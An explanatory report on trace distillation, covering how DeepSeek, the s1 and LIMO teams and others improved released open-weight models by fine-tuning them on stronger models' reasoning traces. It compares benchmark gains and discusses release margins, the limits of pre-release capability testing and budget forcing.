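# Adding reasoning to released open models by training them on stronger models' reasoning traces

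## Base models, reasoning traces and release margins

Trace distillation is a way to improve a language model by training it further on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by a stronger model. A trace includes the answer and its justification, as well as the approaches the stronger model tried and the checks and corrections it made along the way.

The method spread from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and six smaller models it had trained on R1's output. University groups and other companies soon used the method too, usually starting from models that Alibaba or Meta had released for anyone to download. Scores on mathematics, programming and science tests rose sharply, sometimes within months of the original model's release.

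Before publishing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, but the results describe only the model as tested. If outsiders can then cheaply make the model much better, the results go out of date, and the developer cannot take the model back.

### Base and instruct models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its output), so that it predicts each next token better. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

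Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. If asked how to descale a kettle, it may continue the text as a forum thread in which a second person reports the same problem. To turn the base model into an assistant, the developer adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict example texts token by token. Here the examples are instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The result is an instruct model.

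Either kind can be the starting model, meaning the released model that somebody trains further. People in the field use the terms loosely, and many "base models" in 2025 projects were instruct models. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) write that the 817 training examples from a project named LIMO work well for fine-tuning "base models", but their table lists LIMO's starting model as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained its student of the same size from the actual base version.

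The choice of baseline can greatly change the apparent gain. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base version of V3, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, rose 62 points, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The instruct version of V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base, already scored 39.2%, so the gain over that version is 39 points.

Even a true base model may have been trained on some reasoning text. Guo and colleagues found web pages full of answers from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data, and they say the data included a significant volume of reasoning traces.

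### Why a release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. The term doesn't cover the training data, which developers often keep private. DeepSeek, for example, did not publish the 800,000 examples it used to train its six smaller models.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, add a filter, fix a fault or shut the model down. Once the company releases the weights, it can delete the download page but not the copies people have already downloaded, and a permissive licence lets those people share them.

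Downloaded weights also don't include the filters a developer runs alongside the model. Guo and colleagues rate the safety of R1 alone as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. They rate it much higher when DeepSeek's service adds a second model that reviews conversations for risk, but someone who downloads R1 doesn't have to run that second model. They also warn that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's own protections. Fine-tuning, including trace distillation, can also add abilities that the model didn't show in any test before release.

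### How trace distillation works

The model that writes the traces is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Developers first collect questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. Many prefer hard questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Light-R1 project gathered a million mathematics problems, had a small model try them, and kept the roughly 76,000 that it seldom solved.

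The teacher then answers each question, often several times with some randomness, and the builders store everything it writes. The traces are long, with the mathematics examples in DeepSeek's own data averaging about 6,100 tokens, or several thousand words. In one example, the model looks for the smallest possible value of a sum of square roots. It treats the sum as a path across a grid, derives a formula using calculus, and then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." It rechecks the derivation, confirms it and continues. Guo and colleagues point out that human-written solutions often leave out this kind of reflection and verification.

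Developers then filter the traces. A program compares final answers in mathematics with the known ones and runs code against tests, while a language model judges answers to other questions. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The choice of checker greatly affects how many traces survive. When Bespoke Labs replaced a rule-based check of mathematics answers with a language model, the share of examples it could keep rose from 25% to 73%. All these checks test the result, so a trace that reaches the right answer through a faulty step can still pass.

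The last step is ordinary SFT on the traces that remain. For a question q and a trace (with its answer) made up of tokens y₁, y₂, … , the training loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, … , yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average of L over the dataset.

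Take the question "17 × 6 = ?" and a trace of two lines:

60 + 42
= 102

Suppose that each number and symbol is one token, and that the student starts with these (invented) probabilities:

| Teacher's token | Student's probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| + | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 42 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 102 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 2.40 before rounding. Two thirds of it comes from the first token, because this student is more likely to guess the product immediately than to split 17 into 10 and 7. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 1.30. The student already predicts the final token, 102, fairly well because 60 and 42 come before it. Given only the question, it might assign 102 a far lower probability. Much of what it has to learn is to take the intermediate steps. In a real trace, the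 word "wait" counts in the sum just as a number does, so the student also learns to check its work.

This loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the traces must be filtered before training. RL uses correctness during training. For R1, DeepSeek had the model attempt each question 16 times, used rules to reward correct answers and proper format, and made the attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely. This takes a lot of compute because the model must generate all those attempts during training, and it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In trace distillation, the student can train on solutions it would almost never have found itself.

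Trace distillation also differs from classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers described in 2015. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full output probabilities. At the first position of the example, the teacher might give 0.7 to "60", 0.2 to "102" and small amounts to thousands of other tokens, and the student would learn to reproduce them all. These probabilities give the student more information per token, but getting them requires the teacher's weights or a service that returns them. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Trace distillation needs only text, so anyone who can obtain a teacher's traces can use it, even without help from the teacher's owner.

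### How traces became available

OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's traces, which it called the raw chain of thought, from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this decision to user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The summary leaves out most of the tokens that a student model would train on.

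Competitors began showing their models' reasoning within three months. On 20 November, DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online and advertised a "transparent thought process in real-time" (DeepSeek, 2024). A week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ as an open-weight model. The programmer Simon Willison asked it how many r's are in "strawberry". The trace he quotes includes "Wait, but maybe I miscounted", followed by a letter-by-letter check of the word (Willison, 2024, *QwQ*). Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December, and Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, reported that its documentation described the "thinking process" as part of the response. But by March 2025, Google was telling developers that its API returned no thoughts.

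R1's release in January 2025 removed the remaining obstacles. Anyone running the weights could read its full reasoning traces, and the licence allowed training other models on its output. DeepSeek also allowed training on output from its paid service, which charged $2.19 per million output tokens. At that price, a thousand mathematics traces of average length cost about $13, and a hundred thousand cost about $1,300, excluding the cost of traces that fail the filter.

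### The tests and how to read them

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in the United States, is one of four tests that recur in nearly all the work on trace distillation. Each year has two 15-problem exams, and every answer is a whole number. Each of the year's 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a difference of six or seven points between two models may be a difference of only two problems.

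MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. The instruct version of V3 already scored 90.2% on it, which left little room to improve. Zhang and colleagues repeat the Light-R1 team's warning that several open training datasets contain some MATH-500 problems, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It includes only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and runs a model's code against test cases. Because the collection keeps growing, two scores are comparable only if they cover problems from the same dates. DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

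The leading models of late 2026 have little room left to improve on these tests. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the top score is 95.45% and Vals AI has decided to stop running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists all four tests as legacy evaluations. The starting models of 2025 had much more room to improve. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scores 50% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's run.

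The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, careful testers sample k answers to each problem and average:

pass@1 = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong; the test score is the mean over all problems. DeepSeek used k = 64 for AIME. This evens out the luck of a single run, though the exam still has only 30 problems.

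Majority voting also draws many samples, but it scores only the most common final answer, which usually gives a higher figure than pass@1. On AIME 2024, R1 gets 79.8% by pass@1 and 86.7% by a majority vote among 64 samples. The version of OpenAI's o1 that Guo and colleagues compare with R1 gets 79.2% by pass@1. The two models are practically tied on that measure, but comparing R1's majority vote with o1's pass@1 would put R1 more than seven points ahead. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a score depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt, the sampling method and the length limit, as well as the weights.

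Another useful measure for comparing students with different teachers is the gap closed, which is the student's gain divided by the difference between its starting score and the teacher's score. A student that goes from 20% to 65% under a teacher at 80% has closed 45 points of a 60-point gap, or 75%. The measure is unstable when the student starts close to the teacher's score, because the divisor is small.

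### The release margin

A release margin is the gap a developer leaves, at release, between a model's measured capability and the level it judges too dangerous to release. Suppose a developer sets that level at 60% on a test of a dangerous skill and publishes a model that scores 45%. The margin is 15 points. If someone fine-tunes the model a few months later and it scores 65%, the margin was too small, and nobody can recall the weights. Experiments can show how large such rises have been, and we discuss later how developers should set the margin.

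DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its instruct version scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and 36.2% on LiveCodeBench. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released the following month, scored 79.8%, 71.5% and 65.9% on the same benchmarks. An assessor relying on the December scores would have badly underestimated what the base model could do with further training, especially in mathematics and code.

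That improvement took large-scale RL by the company that had made the model, and few outsiders could have paid for it. Trace distillation puts the same kind of improvement within reach of a university group. The cases from 2025 show how much released weights can improve after their developer has assessed them, but mainly on mathematics, code and science questions, where answers are easy to check. Developers would hold a model back because of other skills, such as breaking into computer systems, and OpenAI did not test full traces on those until November 2026.

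## DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek made the six distilled models it released alongside R1 by further training other companies' open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used the same examples and nearly the same settings for all six, so the results can be compared across very different model sizes.

### How DeepSeek built the 800,000 examples

DeepSeek made R1 in stages. It first applied RL alone to the base version of V3. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output switched between English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek then took R1-Zero traces that ended in correct answers, had people and V3 rewrite several thousand of them in a readable first-person style, and fine-tuned the base version of V3 on these. It then ran RL on reasoning questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language, and used the resulting checkpoint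 (saved version) to generate most of a much larger set of examples. Finally, DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base version of V3 on the larger set and ran a second round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The six students trained on that same larger set, so their teacher was the checkpoint after the first round of RL, not the finished R1, although an appendix of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes the examples as R1's. The checkpoint was slightly weaker than R1, scoring 74.0% on AIME 2024 (about six points lower), 70.7% on GPQA Diamond (about one point lower) and 63.5% on LiveCodeBench (about two points lower).

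About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning traces. DeepSeek had the checkpoint attempt each question several times and kept only the correct attempts. The preceding RL round had used only questions whose answers a rule could check. Here DeepSeek added questions for which a rule wasn't enough, and had V3 compare each attempt with a reference answer, explain its analysis in detail and judge the attempt correct or incorrect. The readability filter also removed traces with long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't report how many attempts it made per question or what share it rejected, so readers can't work out how much the filtering improved on the checkpoint's ordinary output.

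The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to turn V3 into an assistant. For some tasks it prompted V3 to write out its thinking before the answer. For simple messages such as "hello", it included no thinking.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
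|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science (multiple choice) | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples and, because their traces are long, about 92% of the tokens. Science makes up just over 1% of each. Any gain on GPQA Diamond must therefore come mostly from ways of reasoning the student learns from mathematics and code, and from the science it learned in pretraining.

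The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek reports that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. An outsider buying the same amount of output from DeepSeek's paid service in early 2025 would have paid about $9,400, plus the cost of the rejected attempts.

DeepSeek took the mathematics questions only from competitions held before 2023, so problems from AIME 2024 can't have entered the training set directly. It also removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. DeepSeek concedes that rephrased versions of older test questions could get past this filter, which matters more for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond than for AIME 2024. The filter also didn't cover the data Alibaba and Meta had used to pretrain their own models.

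### Six starting models and one recipe

The starting models were between six weeks and six months old when the distilled versions came out.

| Starting model | Released | Version | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | base, specialised in mathematics | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | base, specialised in mathematics | 0.00008 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | base | 0.00007 |
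| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | base | 0.00006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | base | 0.00005 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | instruct | 0.00002 |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. DeepSeek calls all six starting models "base models", but Meta published Llama 3.3 only as an instruct model, so the largest student could already follow instructions before distillation.

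The training consisted only of SFT. Each student went through the examples two or three times, in batches of 64, with up to 32,768 tokens per example. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch can move the parameters, was lower for the larger models and fell during training to a tenth of its initial value. Three passes came to about 13 billion tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, which puts Qwen2.5's pretraining at roughly 18 trillion. The students based on Qwen2.5 were therefore trained on less than a thousandth as much text as in their pretraining.

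DeepSeek left out RL, writing that it wanted to show the effect of distillation alone and leave RL to others. It also writes that adding an RL stage "could substantially boost model performance", so the scores below are not the best these six models could have reached in January 2025.

### Scores before and after

DeepSeek published these results, all in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 |
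|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 83.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 93.9 | 80.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 80.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 94.5 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 74.6 | 13.4 |
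| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 78.3 | 26.7 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 97.3 | 86.7 |

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME 2024 mathematics benchmark, but it scores about half as much as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench and less than nine points above random guessing on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model this small outperforms "the best closed-source models", but this is true only for mathematics, and only against models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not trained to write long traces. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, was level with R1 on AIME.

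Extra size helps the smaller models much more. Going from 1.5B to 7B adds almost 27 points on AIME, while going from 14B to 32B adds 2.9, which is less than one problem. While making R1, DeepSeek also fine-tuned the base version of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on the same examples. Before the final round of RL, that model scored 78.1% on AIME, 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and 64.6% on LiveCodeBench. It beat the 32B student by only about five points on AIME, but by nine on GPQA Diamond and seven on LiveCodeBench.

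The 7B student solves 55.5% of AIME problems in a single attempt but 83.3% by majority vote, which matches the 32B student's voting score. With a vote over 64 samples per problem, the Llama-based 70B student ties with R1. A user with spare computing power can therefore get considerably better results from the small students than their pass@1 scores suggest, at least where the final answer is short enough to vote on.

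DeepSeek did not publish scores for the six starting models. For most of them, the nearest substitutes are the scores that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives for instruct models of the same family and size. The gains below are DeepSeek's scores for the distilled models minus these substitutes.

| Instruct model | AIME 2024 | Gain | GPQA Diamond | Gain | LiveCodeBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
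| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9 | 28.0 | 29.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.8 | 53.8 | 49.5 | 12.6 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 44.1 | 32.8 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 28.8 |

The 32B student solves about 16 more of the 30 AIME problems than the instruct model Alibaba had made from the same base, and it answers about 25 more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. The Qwen team's tables don't include Llama 3.3 70B, but that model scored 50% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's run, which suggests that the student trained from it gained about 15 points.

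This comparison is inexact, partly because all five students in the table were trained from base models but are compared with instruct versions. A base model usually does worse on such tests than its instruct version, as V3's did on AIME, so the gains would probably be larger if measured from the base models. The instruct version is still the fairer baseline for judging a release, because the public already had it.

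The two smallest Qwen students also started from models specialised in mathematics, while the table lists the general ones. A mathematics-trained instruct model might have scored higher on AIME, so the table may overstate the gain there. The difference is unlikely to explain much of a 46-point gain, since DeepSeek measured Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, from the previous generation, at only 7.9%. On code, the table may well understate the gain, because a mathematics model could start below the general one.

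The test conditions also differed. The Qwen team used LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025, and DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025. The 32B student scored 54.5% on the Qwen team's selection, which would make its gain 28 points instead of 31. Each company also wrote its own prompts. None of this casts doubt on the AIME result, but the four points that the 1.5B student gained on GPQA Diamond could easily be an artefact of the testing.

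The students write far longer answers, and DeepSeek's tests of R1 and GPT-4o suggest that they also learned how to make use of the extra tokens. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens in total. Giving GPT-4o more computation by sampling more answers helped little. A vote among 64 answers raised its AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%. Those answers are independent of one another, so a mistake in one can't lead to a correction in the next, whereas a model writing a long trace can go back over its earlier steps.

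Distillation may also have made the students worse at following instructions. In the Qwen team's tests, the 32B student followed explicit instructions about format and content 72.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. DeepSeek had trained the students mainly for reasoning, so a drop of this kind isn't surprising.

### The same base model trained with RL

The gains alone don't show that the teacher's traces were necessary, because any serious training on hard problems might have brought out unused ability in Qwen2.5-32B. To test this, DeepSeek trained the same base model with large-scale RL and no traces from a stronger model.

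The run used mathematics, code and science questions and the same RL method as R1. At each step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek continued for over 10,000 steps, or more than five million attempts. The distilled model was trained on between 1.6 and 2.4 million examples, counting repeats. DeepSeek named the result of the RL run Qwen2.5-32B-Zero and compared it with the distilled model and QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model Alibaba had released in November 2024.

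| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with RL | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 91.6 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 90.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with traces | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 94.3 | 83.3 |

RL raised the model's AIME score well above the instruct version's 18.8%. It also brought the model level with Alibaba's own reasoning model, so DeepSeek can't have run the training badly. Yet the student trained on traces scored higher than the RL model by 25.6 points on AIME, 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Even with a vote among 64 answers, the RL model scored below the student's single attempts.

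Smaller models had more trouble with RL. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts on a 7B and a 16B model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B did better, reaching 22.3%. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, before o1 came out, and DeepSeek chose it so that reasoning traces copied from the web couldn't explain the result. The 7B student, which started from the next generation of the same line, scored 55.5%. A 7B model can evidently produce long chains of thought, even though RL had trouble getting it to find them unaided.

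DeepSeek concludes that distillation is "both economical and effective" and that small models trained with large-scale RL may not even match it. The claim that it is economical needs qualifying, because the comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. R1-Zero, whose traces seeded the process, took 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. R1 took another 41,000 hours, part of which went into the checkpoint that generated the examples. Both models also depended on the pretraining of V3. DeepSeek doesn't publish GPU hours for either of the 32B runs, so their costs can't be compared even with the teacher excluded.

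Omitting the teacher's cost matters to a company that wants to build a reasoning model and has no teacher. It must pay for RL somewhere, and this experiment doesn't show that traces are cheaper. DeepSeek adds that progress beyond the present frontier may still need stronger base models and more RL. The teacher's cost is irrelevant to someone who has just downloaded Qwen2.5-32B, because DeepSeek has already paid it and gives the weights away. That person faces the choice DeepSeek tested, and traces are the better option by a wide margin.

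The experiment also compares one RL recipe with one set of traces. The two runs used different data, and DeepSeek reports no repeat of either. RL could certainly achieve more at this size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a score of 79.5% on AIME 2024 for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025 after training it with both SFT and RL. That is seven points more than DeepSeek's student. The 47% is therefore what DeepSeek achieved with RL at the time, and it does not establish a limit on what the base model could learn that way.

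Alibaba's Qwen team nevertheless reached a similar conclusion about small models. It reported that distillation from stronger teachers "significantly outperforms reinforcement learning in performance and training efficiency", and it used distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models. In the first of two phases, the student trained on text from the teacher, as DeepSeek's students had. In the second, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in classic distillation. The finding therefore supports distillation in general more than it supports training on the teacher's text alone.

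### The repeat of May 2025

On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, which reasoned at greater length, averaging 23,000 tokens per AIME question instead of 12,000. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. DeepSeek trained one new student model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on R1-0528's traces. The starting model had been public for barely a month, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepSeek updates its R1 model and releases an efficient distilled 8B version*.

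This time the starting point was much more advanced. DeepSeek lists it as "Qwen3 8B Base", a pretrained model, in the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. But Alibaba's pretraining had included a stage of about five trillion tokens with a higher share of science, code and reasoning text. Alibaba had also already released the finished version, Qwen3-8B, which it had trained to reason by distilling its own larger models. Qwen3-8B scores 29.1% on AIME 2024 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it scores 76.0%, higher than any of the six January students. DeepSeek compares the new student with Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

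| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, with reasoning | 85.7 | 81.5 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 91.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 73.3 |

DeepSeek points out that the student gained ten points on AIME 2024 and matched an Alibaba model almost thirty times its size. On AIME 2025 it gained nine points but remained five behind the larger model. Both 8B models come from the same base, so the difference between them reflects their different teachers and training recipes, not the effect of adding reasoning to a model that had none.

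Part of the ten-point gain may come from different token limits in the tests. DeepSeek let its models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, but its figures for Qwen3-8B match those in the Qwen team's report, where the limit on AIME was 38,912. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores nothing. DeepSeek ran no RL control this time. The news article *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* lists the fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed, so the number of traces behind the gain is unknown.

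On GPQA Diamond, the student answered about two fewer questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, although its teacher scored almost ten points higher than the original R1 and twenty points higher than the student.

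## s1 and LIMO, trained on about a thousand traces

DeepSeek trained its student models on 800,000 examples but did not establish how many they needed. Two university groups soon tried about a thousand. One, mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, published s1 at the end of January 2025. The other, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published LIMO in early February. Both groups started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and their models scored 50% or more on AIME 2024.

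### How the s1 team chose its examples

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included old AIME exams, science olympiads, law and logic questions from standardised tests, and 182 probability problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams. The team obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for every question from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, during the few months when Google's API still returned the traces. They also removed questions that shared an eight-word sequence with the tests they planned to use for evaluation.

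Three filters then reduced the pool to 1,000.

- **Quality.** The team dropped questions on which the API had failed, and those with formatting faults such as references to missing images. This left 51,581.
- **Difficulty.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempted each question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts. The team dropped any question that either model solved, leaving 24,496.
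- **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions by field. A program then repeatedly picked a field at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long traces, until it had 1,000 questions from 50 fields.

The team exempted 384 of the 1,000 questions from the last two filters because it trusted their sources. Geometry is the largest field, with 109 questions, but the set also has 41 in biology and 32 in quantum theory.

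None of the filters checks whether Gemini's answer is right, and Claude judged only 53.6% of the answers in the final set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong answers because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning more than the solutions. DeepSeek, by contrast, had kept only correct attempts at its reasoning questions.

To produce the 1,000 training examples, the team first generated traces for all 59,029 questions and had two models attempt most of them. Training then took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 GPU hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 per GPU hour DeepSeek assumed for its own runs.

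### Scores before and after s1

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 56.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 73.3 | 85.5 |

The student solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 8 for the starting model and 18 for the teacher, closing 70% of the gap between them. On GPQA Diamond, it answered about 15 more of the 198 questions correctly than the starting model. It beat o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's reasoning model, on both mathematics tests but was almost 17 points behind it on science.

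s1's 23-point gain on AIME may be an underestimate. Muennighoff and colleagues ran each model once, always taking its most probable next token, and got 26.7% for the starting model. Alibaba's own figure is 18.8%, and the LIMO team, averaging 16 attempts per problem, got 16.5%. s1's gain would be more than 30 points from either of those baselines.

### Random, diverse and unfiltered training sets

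To test whether the filters mattered, the s1 team trained the same starting model on other selections from the pool. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, for the difference between each resulting model's score and that of the model trained on the chosen 1,000. In these runs the team capped the model's thinking at about 30,000 tokens, which changes some scores slightly.

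| Training set | AIME 2024 | Interval | GPQA Diamond | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | – | 57.6 | – |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | −27 to −3 | 52.0 | −12.6 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7 | −40.0 to −10.0 | 54.6 | −10.1 to 5.1 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13.3 to 20.0 | 58.1 | −6.6 to 8.6 |

On AIME, the chosen set clearly beat the random set and the evenly spread one. On GPQA Diamond, the intervals for its advantage include zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Taking the 1,000 longest traces gave the highest GPQA Diamond score, 59.6%. On MATH-500, every selection scored between 90% and 93%, compared with 84% for the starting model. Careful selection therefore helped on the hardest problems, while almost any thousand traces gave most of the gain on easier ones.

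Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours, 56 times as many, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the larger set offers no substantial gain. But the interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage for the full set. The intervals also account only for chance in the choice of test questions. A second random draw of 1,000 examples, or a second training run, might have scored differently.

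### Budget forcing

The s1 paper also introduced budget forcing, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers and requires no training. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes thinking and moves on to its answer. To shorten the thinking, a program inserts that marker early, and the model gives the best answer it has. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues thinking.

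In the team's example, the model is asked how many r's are in "raspberry". It spells out the word, skips one of the two r's near the end, counts two and tries to stop. The program adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells the word again, finds three and writes that it had read too quickly.

On AIME 2024, blocking the marker four times raised s1's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Blocking it six times gave no further gain. The evidence for choosing "Wait" is even weaker. With the marker blocked twice, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word each gave 50.0%, a difference of one problem. The team reports that scores can change between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can alter one token thousands of tokens into a trace and lead to a different answer.

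The team graphs accuracy rising steadily with thinking time, and calls this the first reproduction of a pattern OpenAI had shown for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the two halves of budget forcing separately and found that most of the rise comes from cutting the model's thinking short. A model cut off early has to answer before it is ready, so its score falls as the limit tightens. This happened with every model on which Wu could enforce a limit, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not been trained on long traces. So a rising curve of this kind is no sign that a model has learned to use extra time.

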